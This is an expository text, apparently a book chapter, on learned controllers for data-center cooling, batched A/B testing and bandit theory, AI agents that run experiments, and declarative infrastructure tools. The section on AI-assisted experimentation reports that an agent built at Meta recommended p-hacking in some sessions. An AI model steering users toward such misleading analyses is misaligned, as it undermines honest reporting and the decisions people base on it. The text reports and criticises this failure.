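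In DCVerse, engineers train several controllers in the twin and store them with notes on the operating conditions that suit each. In each cycle while the plant runs, the software updates the twin with the latest readings, collects a proposed action from each suitable controller and simulates the proposed actions. It replaces any action that would break a safety limit with the nearest safe one, then sends the best action to the plant. An expert checks that action first if the owner wants.

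An owner could use the twin only for tests before the handover, and the controller would then be a finished product. DCVerse keeps the twin running after the handover, so somebody has to maintain it for as long as the controller operates.

How far the owner can trust the twin depends on how far ahead it has to predict. Zhang and colleagues cite a bound on the difference between a controller's total reward in a model and on the plant. The part that comes from errors in the model's predictions is

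2γRα/(1 − γ)².

R is the largest reward in one step, and γ, the discount factor, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The error α is the largest difference between the model's and the plant's probabilities for any result of a single step. A model with α = 0.01 would be very good. With γ = 0.99, the controller in effect plans about 100 steps ahead, or eight hours at five minutes a step, and the bound is 198R. If rewards are never negative, the total reward cannot exceed 100R, so this bound guarantees nothing. If the controller plans only three steps ahead (γ = 2/3), the bound is 0.12R out of a possible 3R, or 4 percent. These are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel, but a twin can still support a claim about the next 15 minutes much better than one about a whole day.

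In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report energy savings of up to 4.09 percent over conventional control in case studies on "a real-world data center cooling system". That phrase could mean either a real plant or a twin of one, so the figure is not clear evidence of savings in operation. Jadhav and Liu's twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling matched a year of records with typical errors of up to 2.7 percent. Some of a twin's errors cancel when it is used to compare two controllers, but an owner should still confirm a 4 percent saving on the plant itself.

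In industry surveys that Zhang and colleagues cite, the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024. Simulating the outcome of each action in advance may help restore that trust, since operators can compare the forecast with what happens next.

### Generating a controller for new conditions

A finished controller needs replacing when the owner adds servers or agrees on a different temperature limit with a tenant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the wait for a replacement in *DCoPilot*. They train a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights for another neural network. It takes the new server load and temperature limit and outputs a controller ready to run.

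The training happens in simulation. A language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, writes several candidate reward functions. The software tests these at the extremes of load and temperature limit, then returns the results to the language model with a prompt for better ones. The software then uses the best reward function to train separate controllers for combinations of five server loads and five temperature limits. The hypernetwork learns to reproduce the behavior of these controllers and to cover the conditions in between. It works only within the trained range, for instance between 100 and 150 servers, and only if the cooling equipment stays the same.

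In a simulated 40-day run, the temperature limit changed on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. DCoPilot's controllers kept average violations of the limit below 0.1 °C. An ordinary learned controller, which needed ten days of retraining after each change, violated the limit by up to 4 °C.

The wait would usually do less harm than that comparison suggests. Owners normally know about new servers weeks in advance and could order a new controller before installing them. They could also return to the old rules while they waited. Preparation still matters, because changes are risky under manual control too. Li and colleagues mention an Equinix data center in Singapore where staff misconfigured the chilled-water system during a planned upgrade in October 2023. The servers overheated, and banking services failed.

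Conventional code did better in the DCoPilot paper's simulations than its summary suggests. The summary gives a range of 0.77 to 8.78 °C for the other methods' temperature violations, but the results table shows only 0.05 to 0.36 °C for PID code written by a language model. In the smaller of two simulated server rooms, DCoPilot achieved a power usage effectiveness of 1.63, substantially better than the PID code's 1.75. In the larger room, the figures were 1.68 and 1.69, so an owner might well prefer the PID code because an engineer can read it.

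The September 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* says of research on reinforcement learning for cooling that "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication." DCoPilot is a good example, because its method is more elaborate than the one used in the Chinese server rooms, but its results come only from simulation.

### The Trane trials: a controller that kept learning

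Two older trials used a controller that kept learning while it ran. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this work by Google, DeepMind and Trane, which supplied the buildings' control systems. One trial was at a university and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The algorithm was similar to Google's 2018 data-center system, but it controlled several chillers at once and demand was less stable.

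Every five minutes, the software chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. It has about a minute to do so. It first generates up to 100,000 combinations that respect fixed limits on the settings. For each combination, ten neural networks then predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each of 24 readings that have to stay within limits, such as the temperature of the water supply.

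The ten networks have the same design but different random starting weights, so their predictions disagree most in situations that the data cover poorly. Let μ be the average prediction and σ the standard deviation among the networks. The software discards a combination if, for any reading with an upper limit,

μ + σ > limit.

It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest μ + σ for energy, which favors settings it can predict with confidence. In 5 percent of decisions, about 14 a day, it instead chooses at random, with a preference for a low μ − σ. Suppose one combination has a predicted energy use of 100 ± 2 units and another 101 ± 6. Under the usual rule, their scores are 102 and 107, so it picks the first, more familiar combination. In an exploratory decision, the scores are 98 and 95, so it is more likely to pick the unfamiliar one. Dual control theory recommends this kind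 of probing.

The software retrained the networks daily on all the data collected so far, so the owner received a new controller each day rather than one finished product.

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the new controller and the existing rules for three months at each site. They left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under the new controller, the chiller plants used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It kept readings within their limits about as often as the existing rules did.

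This is a stronger test than comparing a few selected days. Alternating for three months gives about 45 days of each kind. By the earlier formula for test length, that is enough to detect a saving of 0.6 times the day-to-day variation, or 6 percent if energy use varies by 10 percent from day to day. The old rules were also better than usual, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the trial.

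### Why the old records were not enough

The developers started with less than a year of operating records under the existing rules. These rules always gave the same response to the same conditions, and many settings rarely changed. When the developers altered a setting in the model's input, the predicted energy use often stayed the same. The model had learned to predict from the weather, the load and other conditions alone. Its errors on past data were small, so the usual measure of accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

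Records from the earlier example, in which an operator always responds to a deviation in the same way, have the same flaw. Nobody can use them to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the conditions. A model in which the setting has no effect may fit these records just as well, but it is useless for choosing the setting.

Luo and colleagues wrote tests for this, modeled on the unit tests programmers use to check small pieces of code. Each test changes one setting and compares the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expect. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a low cooling load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. The engineers assembled a few dozen such relationships. The average error on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model, and they accepted somewhat less accurate predictions of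 past data in exchange.

They also cut the inputs from 176 readings to 50 so that the networks had to rely more on the settings. That still wasn't enough for the pumps that send water to the cooling towers, so the developers discarded the old records and trained only on data from days when the new controller ran, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. They attribute the problem to the pumps having always changed together with other things under the old rules.

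The logs from China must have had some of the same weakness, but the controllers trained on them worked. One likely reason is that a penalty kept their actions close to past practice. Their changes were also smaller: they adjusted fans and valves, while the Trane system made changes such as running a different number of pumps.

An owner can arrange the necessary variation before the handover so that the controller doesn't have to explore afterwards. Google did this with its predictive controller for server floors, which performed better with data from three hours of deliberate variation than with a week of ordinary records. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), that controller started with little or no prior knowledge of the data center.

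### How a fixed controller goes stale

Chillers lose capacity over months or years as minerals, biofilms, dirt and corrosion build up on their heat exchangers. Cleaning restores their efficiency at once. A fixed controller may therefore become wrong gradually as the chiller gets dirty, and then suddenly when someone cleans it.

A fixed controller can also fail when a sensor's error changes. In one of the Trane buildings, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main thermometer on the water supply. A set point of 45 °F at the chiller therefore produced water that measured 43 °F at the main thermometer, colder than necessary. The software learned to use a set point of 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F, the warmest allowed. This saved energy. But if a technician had later corrected the chiller's thermometer, a fixed controller that had learned the same set point would have kept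 using it, and the water would have been 2 °F above the limit.

Daily retraining would not have solved this immediately either, because after two months, one new day makes up less than 2 percent of the training data. A simple check on the main thermometer would react within minutes, so limits should be separate from the learned controller.

Weather changes the job as well. On cold days, some plants can cool water without running the chillers' compressors, which requires different settings and limits. A controller trained only on summer records has no training data for this mode. Changes to the building's software can have a similar effect. During the trials, engineers repeatedly changed the code that carries out the controller's commands.

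The savings increased as one of the trials went on. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller learned from more data, engineers fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for savings. The trial cannot separate these causes, so it doesn't show how much less a controller frozen after the first month would have saved.

### Why the two sets of savings cannot be compared

The two projects measured different things, so we can't conclude that finished controllers save more just because 14 to 21 percent is higher than 9 and 13 percent.

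| | Zhan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment controlled | Fans and water valves in server rooms | Chillers, cooling towers and pumps |
| Energy counted | Air-cooling units, relative to the servers | The whole chiller plant |
| Compared with | A PID controller on each unit | Building rules, tuned before the trial |
| Method of comparison | Periods with similar server loads | Alternating days, adjusted for weather and load |
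| Learning after installation | New training every few months, as a proposal | New training every day |
| Reported saving | 14–21% | 9% and 13% |

A fair test of continued learning would alternate between a frozen copy of the controller and one that keeps learning, on the same plant, for several months. The difference in performance would be what the owner loses by accepting a finished product. Neither project ran this test, so an owner has to watch for the loss after installation.

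### A procedure for accepting and replacing a controller

1. Before training begins, check that the records contain real variation in every setting that the controller will change. If they don't, vary the settings deliberately for a few hours or days, within safe limits and at different loads.

2. Write the operating limits into separate code that can block any command. Limits on settings are easy to enforce, but limits on results, such as a temperature an hour later, depend on predictions. Then replay a year of records and look for moments when the limits leave no permitted action. The Trane system had 59 limits on its settings, and the developers discovered during operation that some of them conflicted.

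3. Test the controller's responses as well as its average accuracy. Engineers who know the plant can list a few dozen changes whose effects they are sure of, including known bad ones. The supplier should also state the range of weather, loads and equipment for which it trained the controller.

4. Let the controller calculate commands for a week or two without carrying them out. Then connect it to part of the equipment, and to the rest only if readings stay within limits.

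5. Alternate it with the old rules by whole days, as in the test of advisory mode, and leave out the hours after each switch. A few days of each can be enough to detect a large saving, but they cover only one kind of weather, so repeat the test in another season.

6. Keep the old rules installed as a fallback. The Trane buildings returned to them automatically when a reading went too far past its limit or the software found no permitted action, and staff could also switch over at any time. A person had to turn the new controller back on, which prevented repeated switching while a fault remained.

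7. Set alarms for slow drift. One method starts with the difference between actual and expected energy use each day, divided by its usual standard deviation. Call this e, and keep a running total S, replacing it each day with S + e − 0.5, or with zero if that is negative. An alarm when S exceeds 5 detects a lasting increase of one standard deviation after about ten days. If the daily errors are independent and normally distributed, false alarms come about once every two and a half years. Sensors need their own alarm, for example on the difference between two thermometers that ought to agree.

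8. Choose an interval for redelivery. Near the cheapest settings, the cost of an error rises roughly with its square, so under steady drift a controller that is t months old wastes about L·t² a month, where L is the monthly waste at an age of one month. If retraining and testing cost F, the cheapest interval in months is

 T = (3F/(2L))^(1/3).

With F = $6,000 and L = $40, the interval is about six months. If better tools cut the cost of redelivery to an eighth, the interval halves to three months. A new check is needed immediately after cleaning, recalibration, new equipment or changes to the control software, regardless of the schedule.

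## Running experiments in batches

The physics of a chiller is well known, so an engineer can work out much of a controller before installing it. People who run an online shop have no such theory to tell them whether a shorter checkout form will sell more shoes, so they show it to some visitors and count the sales. They propose a change, test it, keep or drop it, and decide what to test next. This loop usually takes days or weeks, which leaves plenty of time for separate deliverables. Whether the job can be divided depends on how often somebody has to look at results before choosing what to do next.

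### How an A/B test works

An A/B test compares the current version of a page (A) with a changed version (B). The team starts with a hypothesis, for instance that a shorter form will raise the share of visitors who buy, and chooses the measure it will use to judge the result. Software then assigns each visitor to A or B at random, so the two groups differ only by chance, apart from the version they see. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write in *Introduction and Motivation* that companies such as Amazon, Google and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year.

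The team also needs to fix the number of visitors in advance. The usual formula, which Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive and recommend, is the one used earlier for alternating days of advice:

n = 16σ²/δ².

Here n is the number of visitors per version, and δ is again the smallest difference worth detecting. For a yes-or-no measure with rate p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p). A test of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when the versions are equally good. Once each version has had n visitors, the team compares them, keeps one and moves on to the next idea.

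Much smaller tests can show large gains that are probably false. Kohavi and his co-authors discuss a published test in which a new page seemed to raise sales by 337 percent. Three of the 82 visitors to the old page bought something, compared with 12 of the 75 visitors to the new one. Detecting a 10 percent improvement would have taken 41,642 visitors per version. They estimate a 63 percent chance that the result was a false positive, even at a company where a third of ideas work.

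### Why the results are worth having

Few companies do that well. Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates of 33 percent for Microsoft as a whole, 15 percent for its search engine Bing, 10 percent for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8 percent for Airbnb's search. Most of the tested ideas therefore failed, although the teams had thought them worth building. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) gives a similar range of 10 to 20 percent for several large technology companies. Companies count successes differently, and most of the underlying reports date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about ideas that AI systems propose today.

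Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report in their slides that at Microsoft about a third of ideas helped, a third made no measurable difference and a third did harm. If the good and bad effects are of similar size, they cancel out on average when a company launches every idea untested. Testing every idea first lets the company launch only the ones that help and keep their whole benefit.

A company has to observe results to get that benefit, but not necessarily one at a time. If the three ideas are unrelated, it can test them all in the same fortnight and lose nothing by choosing them in advance.

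### One test, one decision

Suppose 5.0 percent of visits to version A end in a purchase (a conversion), compared with 5.5 percent for version B. One million more visitors will come, 5,000 a day. Sending them all to B would bring 5,000 more conversions than sending them all to A, but nobody knows yet which version is better.

With δ = 0.005 and an average rate of 5.25 percent, the formula gives about 32,000 visitors per version, or 13 days of traffic. During the test, 32,000 people see the worse version, which costs 160 conversions. Afterwards the shop sends everyone to whichever version did better. The standard error of the measured difference is

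√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.055 × 0.945)/32,000] = 0.00176,

so the true difference is 2.8 standard errors, and A comes out ahead by luck only 0.2 percent of the time. That mistake would cost the remaining 936,000 visitors' share of the gain, 4,680 conversions, so the risk costs about 11 on average. The total loss is 171 conversions, and the shop captures 96.6 percent of the 5,000.

Even perfect feedback after every visitor could add at most those 171. Test size also matters less than one might expect.

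| Visitors per version | Chance of choosing A by mistake | Share of the gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 93% |
| 32,000 | 0.2% | 97% |
| 100,000 | Almost none | 90% |

Any size from about 13,000 to 49,000 captures at least 95 percent.

The decision rule matters more. Many teams keep A unless B's lead is statistically significant, and a test of this size misses significance about one time in five. Under that rule the shop captures only 79 percent of the gain. Requiring significance makes sense if B costs more to maintain, or if most of the team's ideas turn out to be harmful. When the two versions cost the same and there is no prior reason to favor either, a better rule is to choose whichever did better in the test.

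### When one test is not enough

The example favors the single test, because the planner knew the size of the effect. If B's true rate is 5.1 percent, the formula requires about 770,000 visitors per version, more than will ever come. The test of 32,000 would then pick the worse version 28 percent of the time and capture 70 percent of the available gain. The best test size, around 120,000 per version, raises this only to 78 percent. The absolute loss is still small, about 220 conversions, because the two versions perform almost equally well.

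A single test loses more of the possible gain when there are many versions. Suppose there are ten, nine at 5.0 percent and one at 5.5 percent. Giving each version 32,000 visitors sends 288,000 people to inferior versions, and the shop captures about 70 percent of the gain. A single test with 20,000 visitors per version captures 76 percent. If the shop instead runs two batches, giving each version 12,000 visitors and then giving the best three 20,000 more, it captures about 80 percent because it stops sending visitors to the seven weakest performers after the first batch.

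A good decision can become a bad one when tastes change. Suppose B is better than A by half a point for the first 500,000 visitors and worse by half a point for the rest. A shop that tests once and stays with B ends up with 160 fewer conversions than if it had never tested. A second test at the moment of the change would save most of the gain, but somebody has to notice the change. Leaving 5 percent of visitors on A would help, but detecting a half-point difference would take about 335,000 visitors.

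Batching is hardest when each idea depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a redesign takes three steps with ten options each, and only one option at each step works with the choices before it. A team that learns the winner of each step before starting the next tests 30 versions in three rounds. To do the same in one batch, it would have to test all 1,000 combinations. If the steps worked independently, the team could vary all three at random in a single test and measure each option separately, so the number of steps alone doesn't rule out a single batch.

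### Bandits and regret

Mathematicians study these choices as multi-armed bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several arms, each with an unknown average payout, and chooses one arm per round for T rounds. For the shop, the arms are versions of the page and the rounds are visitors. The player can use each round to learn about an arm (exploration, as in the probing of physical plants) or to play the arm that looks best so far.

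The usual measure of failure is regret, the expected payout lost by not playing the best arm every time:

R_T = T·μ* − Σ E[μ(a_t)], summed over the T rounds,

where μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(a_t) that of the arm chosen in round t. With two arms, regret is the gap Δ between them times the expected number of rounds spent on the worse one. The single test of 32,000 per version has a regret of 171 conversions.

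A fully sequential player sees each result before choosing again, while a batched player sees results only at the end of each batch. With two arms, the lowest regret a fully sequential player can guarantee over T rounds grows like log(TΔ²)/Δ when the gap Δ between the arms' mean rewards is large enough to detect, and like √T in the worst case over all gaps.

### How few batches are enough

Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, give a simple method for any number of arms K and any number of batches B. Let q = T^(1/B). In batch i, every arm still in play gets about qⁱ rounds. After the batch, the player drops each arm whose average trails the leader's by at least

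√(2 ln(2KTB)/c),

where c is the number of rounds each surviving arm has had so far. The last batch goes entirely to the arm with the best average. They prove that the regret is at most

9·T^(1/B)·ln(2KTB)·Σ(1/Δᵢ),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm.

The factor T^(1/B) is the increase in regret caused by batching. If the batches grow by a factor of q, a player who could have dropped an arm after 1,000 rounds may have to wait until about round 1,000q to check the results. When T is one million, the factor is 100 with 3 batches, 10 with 6 and 2.7 with 14. Fourteen is roughly the natural logarithm of a million, and in general, on the order of log T batches are enough to keep the factor constant as T grows. Checking after every round instead would improve regret by at most a constant multiple.

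This guarantee is too loose to help the shop. With 14 batches, it limits the loss to about 86,000 conversions, but the shop could lose at most 5,000. The method assumes only that payouts lie between 0 and 1, so it allows for much more noise than a 5 percent conversion rate produces. If the shop followed it exactly, it would send about 220,000 visitors to A before choosing and capture 78 percent of the gain. A shop would do better to use batches that grow in size, but decide when to drop an option with a rule based on its own data.

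*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for two arms, far fewer batches suffice if the aim is to limit the worst-case regret over all gaps. Its policy splits each batch before the last equally between the arms, but commits early if one arm is clearly better. Otherwise, it commits to the leading arm in the last batch, since results from further exploration would come too late to use. With M batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly like T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

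| Batches | Growth of worst-case regret | Multiple of the sequential rate at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2.7 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1.6 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1.25 |
| One per round | T^(1/2) | 1 |

The third batch brings most of the improvement, and about log log T batches are enough to reach the sequential rate.

Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations with a gap of 0.1 between the arms. With normally distributed payouts and between 10,000 and 40,000 rounds, five well-chosen batches had lower regret than UCB2, a standard algorithm that used about 50. UCB2 did somewhat better in most of the other settings. Five batches of equal size did poorly, because the first batch uses a fifth of all rounds for exploration even when the better arm is obvious much sooner. Perchet and colleagues calculate that if each batch of a medical trial takes six months to show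 results, their method would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 batches and 28 years.

These results assume that each arm's payouts are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. If payouts can change arbitrarily, Esfandiari and colleagues prove that regret is at least on the order of T/B, so matching the sequential player requires at least on the order of √(T/K) batches. For two versions and a million visitors, that is about 700 batches, compared with 14 when the distributions are fixed.

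A similar split appears when the shop chooses a version for each visitor based on features such as age or location. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that payouts depend linearly on those features. If the features are independent random draws from a fixed normal distribution, a number of batches of order log log T is enough. If the features can arrive in any order, the shop needs at least on the order of √T batches, or about a thousand for a million visitors. In that case, an adversary could send a kind of visitor the shop has never seen just after it commits to a batch. A holiday or a news story can have much the same effect by bringing in a new crowd.

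### What separates easy problems from hard ones

Bandit players can pull the same arm as often as they like. Many jobs instead involve choosing a limited number of different items, such as suppliers, advertisements or sensor locations. For these jobs, theorists calculate the adaptivity gap, the worst-case ratio between the best result from an adaptive plan and the best result from a fixed one.

*Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) proves that the gap is exactly e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for one broad class of problems, so some fixed plan always achieves at least 63 percent of the best adaptive result. In these problems, each item turns out well or badly independently of the others, adding an item never hurts, and each addition helps less the more one already has ("submodular" means diminishing returns of this kind). The constraint can be a limit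 on the number of items or something more general.

In an advertising version of their worst case, a company wants one successful advertisement in each of 100 towns and can afford 10,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The best fixed plan makes 100 attempts per town and succeeds in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, of them. An adaptive planner moves on as soon as a town has its success and succeeds in about 96 towns. Its entire advantage comes from not making more attempts in towns that already have a successful advertisement.

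In other problems, one result changes the value of all the remaining options. Suppose a delivery company wants to find the highest of 100 possible fees that its customers will accept, and each test gives a clear yes or no. If it starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining fees after each answer, it needs at most seven tests. A plan fixed in advance has to test all 100, because the change from yes to no could lie between any two neighboring fees. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) uses this kind of search to prove that the ratio between the tests needed by a fixed plan and by an adaptive one can be at least of order n/log n for n options. In this example the ratio is about 14 for 100 fees and 100 for 1,000, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of fees.

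A few batches also remove most of that gap. The company can test every tenth level in one round, then test the nine levels between the last yes and the first no in the next.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10, then 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 4 each | 12 |
| 7 | 1 each | 7 |

If each round takes a month and tests are cheap, two rounds are clearly a better choice than seven.

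The gap can be large when results depend on one another, and Asadpour and Nazerzadeh note that their bound fails without independence. The gap can also be large because of the goal. In the advertising example, the company wanted to get the most from a fixed budget. If it must instead complete the job at the lowest cost, stopping early becomes valuable even when attempts are independent. A company that needs one successful advertisement, with a 50 percent chance per attempt, makes two attempts on average if it can stop at the first success, while a fixed plan needs ten to be 99.9 percent sure of a success. Golovin and Krause cite an earlier proof that in one such covering problem the gap grows in proportion to the number of items.

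Before fixing a plan, an owner can ask what a surprising first result would change. If it would only rule out a few attempts, spending a fixed budget in one batch usually loses little. But the plan needs at least a second round if the result would change which options make sense.

### AI systems that design and run tests

Recent AI systems have taken over several parts of this loop. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes a system that tunes recommendation software. The system proposes settings, writes the code for a live test, chooses the test's traffic share, control group and duration, collects the results, and stores them for its next proposals. A person must review each test before it starts.

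Companies put the human check at different points. In *AgentX* (2026), an agent prepares experiments for an industrial recommender, but its instructions forbid it to create an A/B test without human action. The system in *A/B Agent* (2026), built on the language model GLM-5.1, has more freedom. It generates strategies, compares their live results with those of related strategies, and refines the good ones. Human experts can stop a strategy that threatens the wider system, but they don't edit strategies or judge their likely benefit.

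The three arrangements probably differ less in speed than in safety. Waiting for visitors is the slowest step, and a better AI doesn't make them arrive sooner. If a test takes 14 days and a reviewer takes one more to approve it, removing the reviewer shortens the cycle from 15 days to 14, a gain of only 7 percent by Gwern's arithmetic.

Other researchers therefore try to replace the visitors with simulated ones. *AgentA/B* (2025) gives language models personas and shopping intentions, splits them into control and treatment groups, and lets them use live websites. It generated 100,000 such agents and presents the results as early evidence of a design's usability, gathered before a company shows the design to customers.

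How closely simulated people resemble real ones varies by experiment. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether language models reproduce the findings of nine laboratory experiments from operations management. The largest Qwen model tested reproduced seven, while a small one failed on six. Some experiments were difficult for every model. The newest models may do better, but these findings were already published, whereas a company wants to know about a page nobody has seen. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that language models are "at best, partial proxies" for people, and that their validity depends on the domain, the outcome and the design of the test.

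Simulations can still reduce the number of real participants a test needs, a use that *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) favors over replacing participants altogether. With a standard statistical adjustment, predictions whose correlation with people's actual behavior is ρ reduce the required sample by a share of up to ρ². With ρ = 0.5, the shop's test could need as few as 24,000 visitors per version instead of 32,000.

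A simulator can also screen ideas. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are good, and the simulator passes 70 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the rest. The company then tests 43 ideas with real visitors and finds 7 of the 10 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how scarce visitors are. The company can estimate both percentages by running the simulator on old tests, as long as the results of those tests were not in the model's training data.

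*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Meta that retrieves, checks and diagnoses test results and leaves launch decisions to people. The team had hoped to automate decisions and perhaps generate hypotheses, but 45 percent of requests simply asked for results. The language model chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary code calculates every number in its reports. In one case the agent took ten minutes to find that a metric was double-counting on certain days, a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

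The agent also helped people fool themselves by recommending "p-hacking" in a number of sessions. P-hacking means searching through analyses until one looks significant, such as by removing days with unfavorable readings. One user asked whether a version had a significant effect in any seven-day period. With twenty independent comparisons at the 5 percent level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Analysts used to have too little time for many such searches, but an agent answers in seconds. Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions and argue that launch decisions should rest on the measure, success criteria and duration set before the test.

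### Choosing the number and size of batches

The table gives a starting point for each kind of job.

| Situation | Plan |
|---|---|
| Two versions, stable tastes, known smallest effect worth finding | One test of 16σ²/δ² per version, then commit |
| Two versions, unknown effect | Two looks, the first one early, then commit |
| Many unrelated versions | Three to five growing batches, dropping weak versions after each |
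| Search along a scale | Two or three rounds of evenly spaced tests |
| Each idea builds on the last result | One batch per idea |
| Changing tastes | A repeat test on a schedule and after any known change |

In the second row, the looks come after roughly 4,000 and 95,000 of a million visitors, based on the formulas of Perchet and colleagues. The early look catches large effects. If a bug in B halves conversions, the difference after 4,000 visitors is about four standard errors, and the shop can stop the test. Otherwise it continues to the second look and chooses whichever version is ahead. In the example, this captures about 95 percent of the gain, nearly as much as the single test, without requiring the shop to know the effect in advance.

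Checking results before an experiment ends requires a stricter threshold for significance. If there is no real difference, testing at five evenly spaced points at the usual 5 percent level produces a false alarm about 14 percent of the time. Stopping early only for differences of at least four standard errors keeps the added risk negligible.

Delayed results limit how many looks are worthwhile. Suppose customers take a week to decide on a purchase. If the shop keeps splitting its traffic while it waits, 17,500 more visitors see the worse version, losing the shop about 90 conversions per look. Since the single test loses only 171 in total, a third or fourth look would have to be very informative to justify that loss. More looks are worthwhile for a site whose visitors buy within minutes. Batches should also cover whole weeks where possible, because weekend visitors may behave differently.

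The owner then orders a test plan. It names the versions, the measure, the number of visitors in each batch, and the rules for dropping a version and making the final choice. A reviewer can check all of this before the first visitor arrives, for example by simulating the plan with identical versions and counting how often it still produces a winner.

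## Operating software infrastructure

An online shop can follow its test plan only while its site is up. Site reliability engineers keep online services running by looking after the servers, databases and networks behind them. They have already divided much of this work. The engineers write down how the system should be set up, fixed code keeps it that way, and people step in when they want a change or when the code can't repair a failure.

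### Declaring a state

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines. An engineer gives it a file that describes the desired state, such as five copies of a shop's web server. A controller then closes the loop by repeatedly comparing the file with what is running and starting or stopping copies until the two match. *Controllers*, part of the Kubernetes documentation, compares this to a thermostat, whose set point corresponds to the file.

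Suppose a machine running two of the five copies fails. The controller detects that only three remain and starts two more on other machines without anyone's approval. The engineer may have written the file months earlier, without having to predict which machine would fail. The file was a one-shot deliverable because a colleague could review it before it took effect. A script that started five copies once and then stopped would be open loop, and the shop would still be running on three.

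The method also works for more complicated software. Arslan's *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes* describes the controllers that the database company PlanetScale uses to run its customers' databases. Engineers use the term "operator" for this kind of program, which does the work without a person.

A controller can correct only what it measures. If it checks only that the declared five copies are running, it does nothing when a new release rejects every payment. It can also undo an emergency repair. If an engineer raises a limit by hand, the controller may restore the old value a minute later, so a lasting repair has to change the file that declares the limit.

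### Reviewing a plan before applying it

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, also works from a file that describes the desired infrastructure, but it acts only when somebody runs it. HashiCorp explains that the "plan" command reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the file and lists the changes that would make them match, without carrying them out. A reviewer can therefore see, for instance, that a small edit to the file would delete a database and create an empty one in its place.

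A team can save a Terraform plan, discuss it and apply it later. HashiCorp guarantees that Terraform will then make only the changes the team approved, even if it runs on a different machine. According to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, Terraform asks for confirmation if it has to make a new plan, but applies a saved one without asking. Approval and execution are therefore separate steps, and a program can handle the execution.

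The approval applies only to the system that the reviewer saw. Educative's *Generate and Review Execution Plan for Terraform*, a training course, notes that Terraform rejects a saved plan once its record of the infrastructure has changed. If other changes arrive at random, on average once every T minutes, the chance that a plan is still valid after a wait of w minutes is

e^(−w/T).

With one change an hour and a six-minute review, the chance that no other change occurs during the review is 90 percent. If colleagues are making a change every five minutes during an incident, it falls to 30 percent. The team would then need more than three reviews on average, or about 20 minutes, to get one plan through. It can avoid most of this delay by stopping other changes during the incident, or by keeping separate records for separate parts of the infrastructure.

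The plan shows what will change, but not whether the change will help. This is a serious limitation when nobody knows why the site is down, but it hardly matters when an engineer is adding a new server and knows what it is for.

### Rules that add and place capacity

An autoscaler changes the number of copies as demand changes. A common rule is

n_new = n × m/m*, rounded up,

where n is the current number of copies, m their average load and m* the target load. If eight copies are 90 percent busy and the target is 60 percent, the rule asks for twelve. The engineer chooses the target, the minimum and maximum number of copies and the time between checks, and the rule makes every later decision. It is a finished controller, like the ones for cooling systems.

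It can also fail in the same way as a badly separated pair of loops in a chemical plant. Suppose new copies take two minutes to start, but the rule runs every 15 seconds and counts copies that have been requested but haven't started. The load on the eight working copies stays at 90 percent, so the rule raises the requested total to 12, then 18, 27 and 41, all within 45 seconds. The designer has to make the rule wait for new copies to start, or leave them out of the calculation until they do.

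A scheduler decides which machine runs each job. It has to decide quickly, so it typically uses a heuristic, a short rule that usually gives a good answer without searching every possibility. AI can write this rule in advance. Google's AlphaEvolve generates many versions of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It produced a scheduling heuristic for Google's own clusters. The AI wrote the code once, and the code then ran continuously without it.

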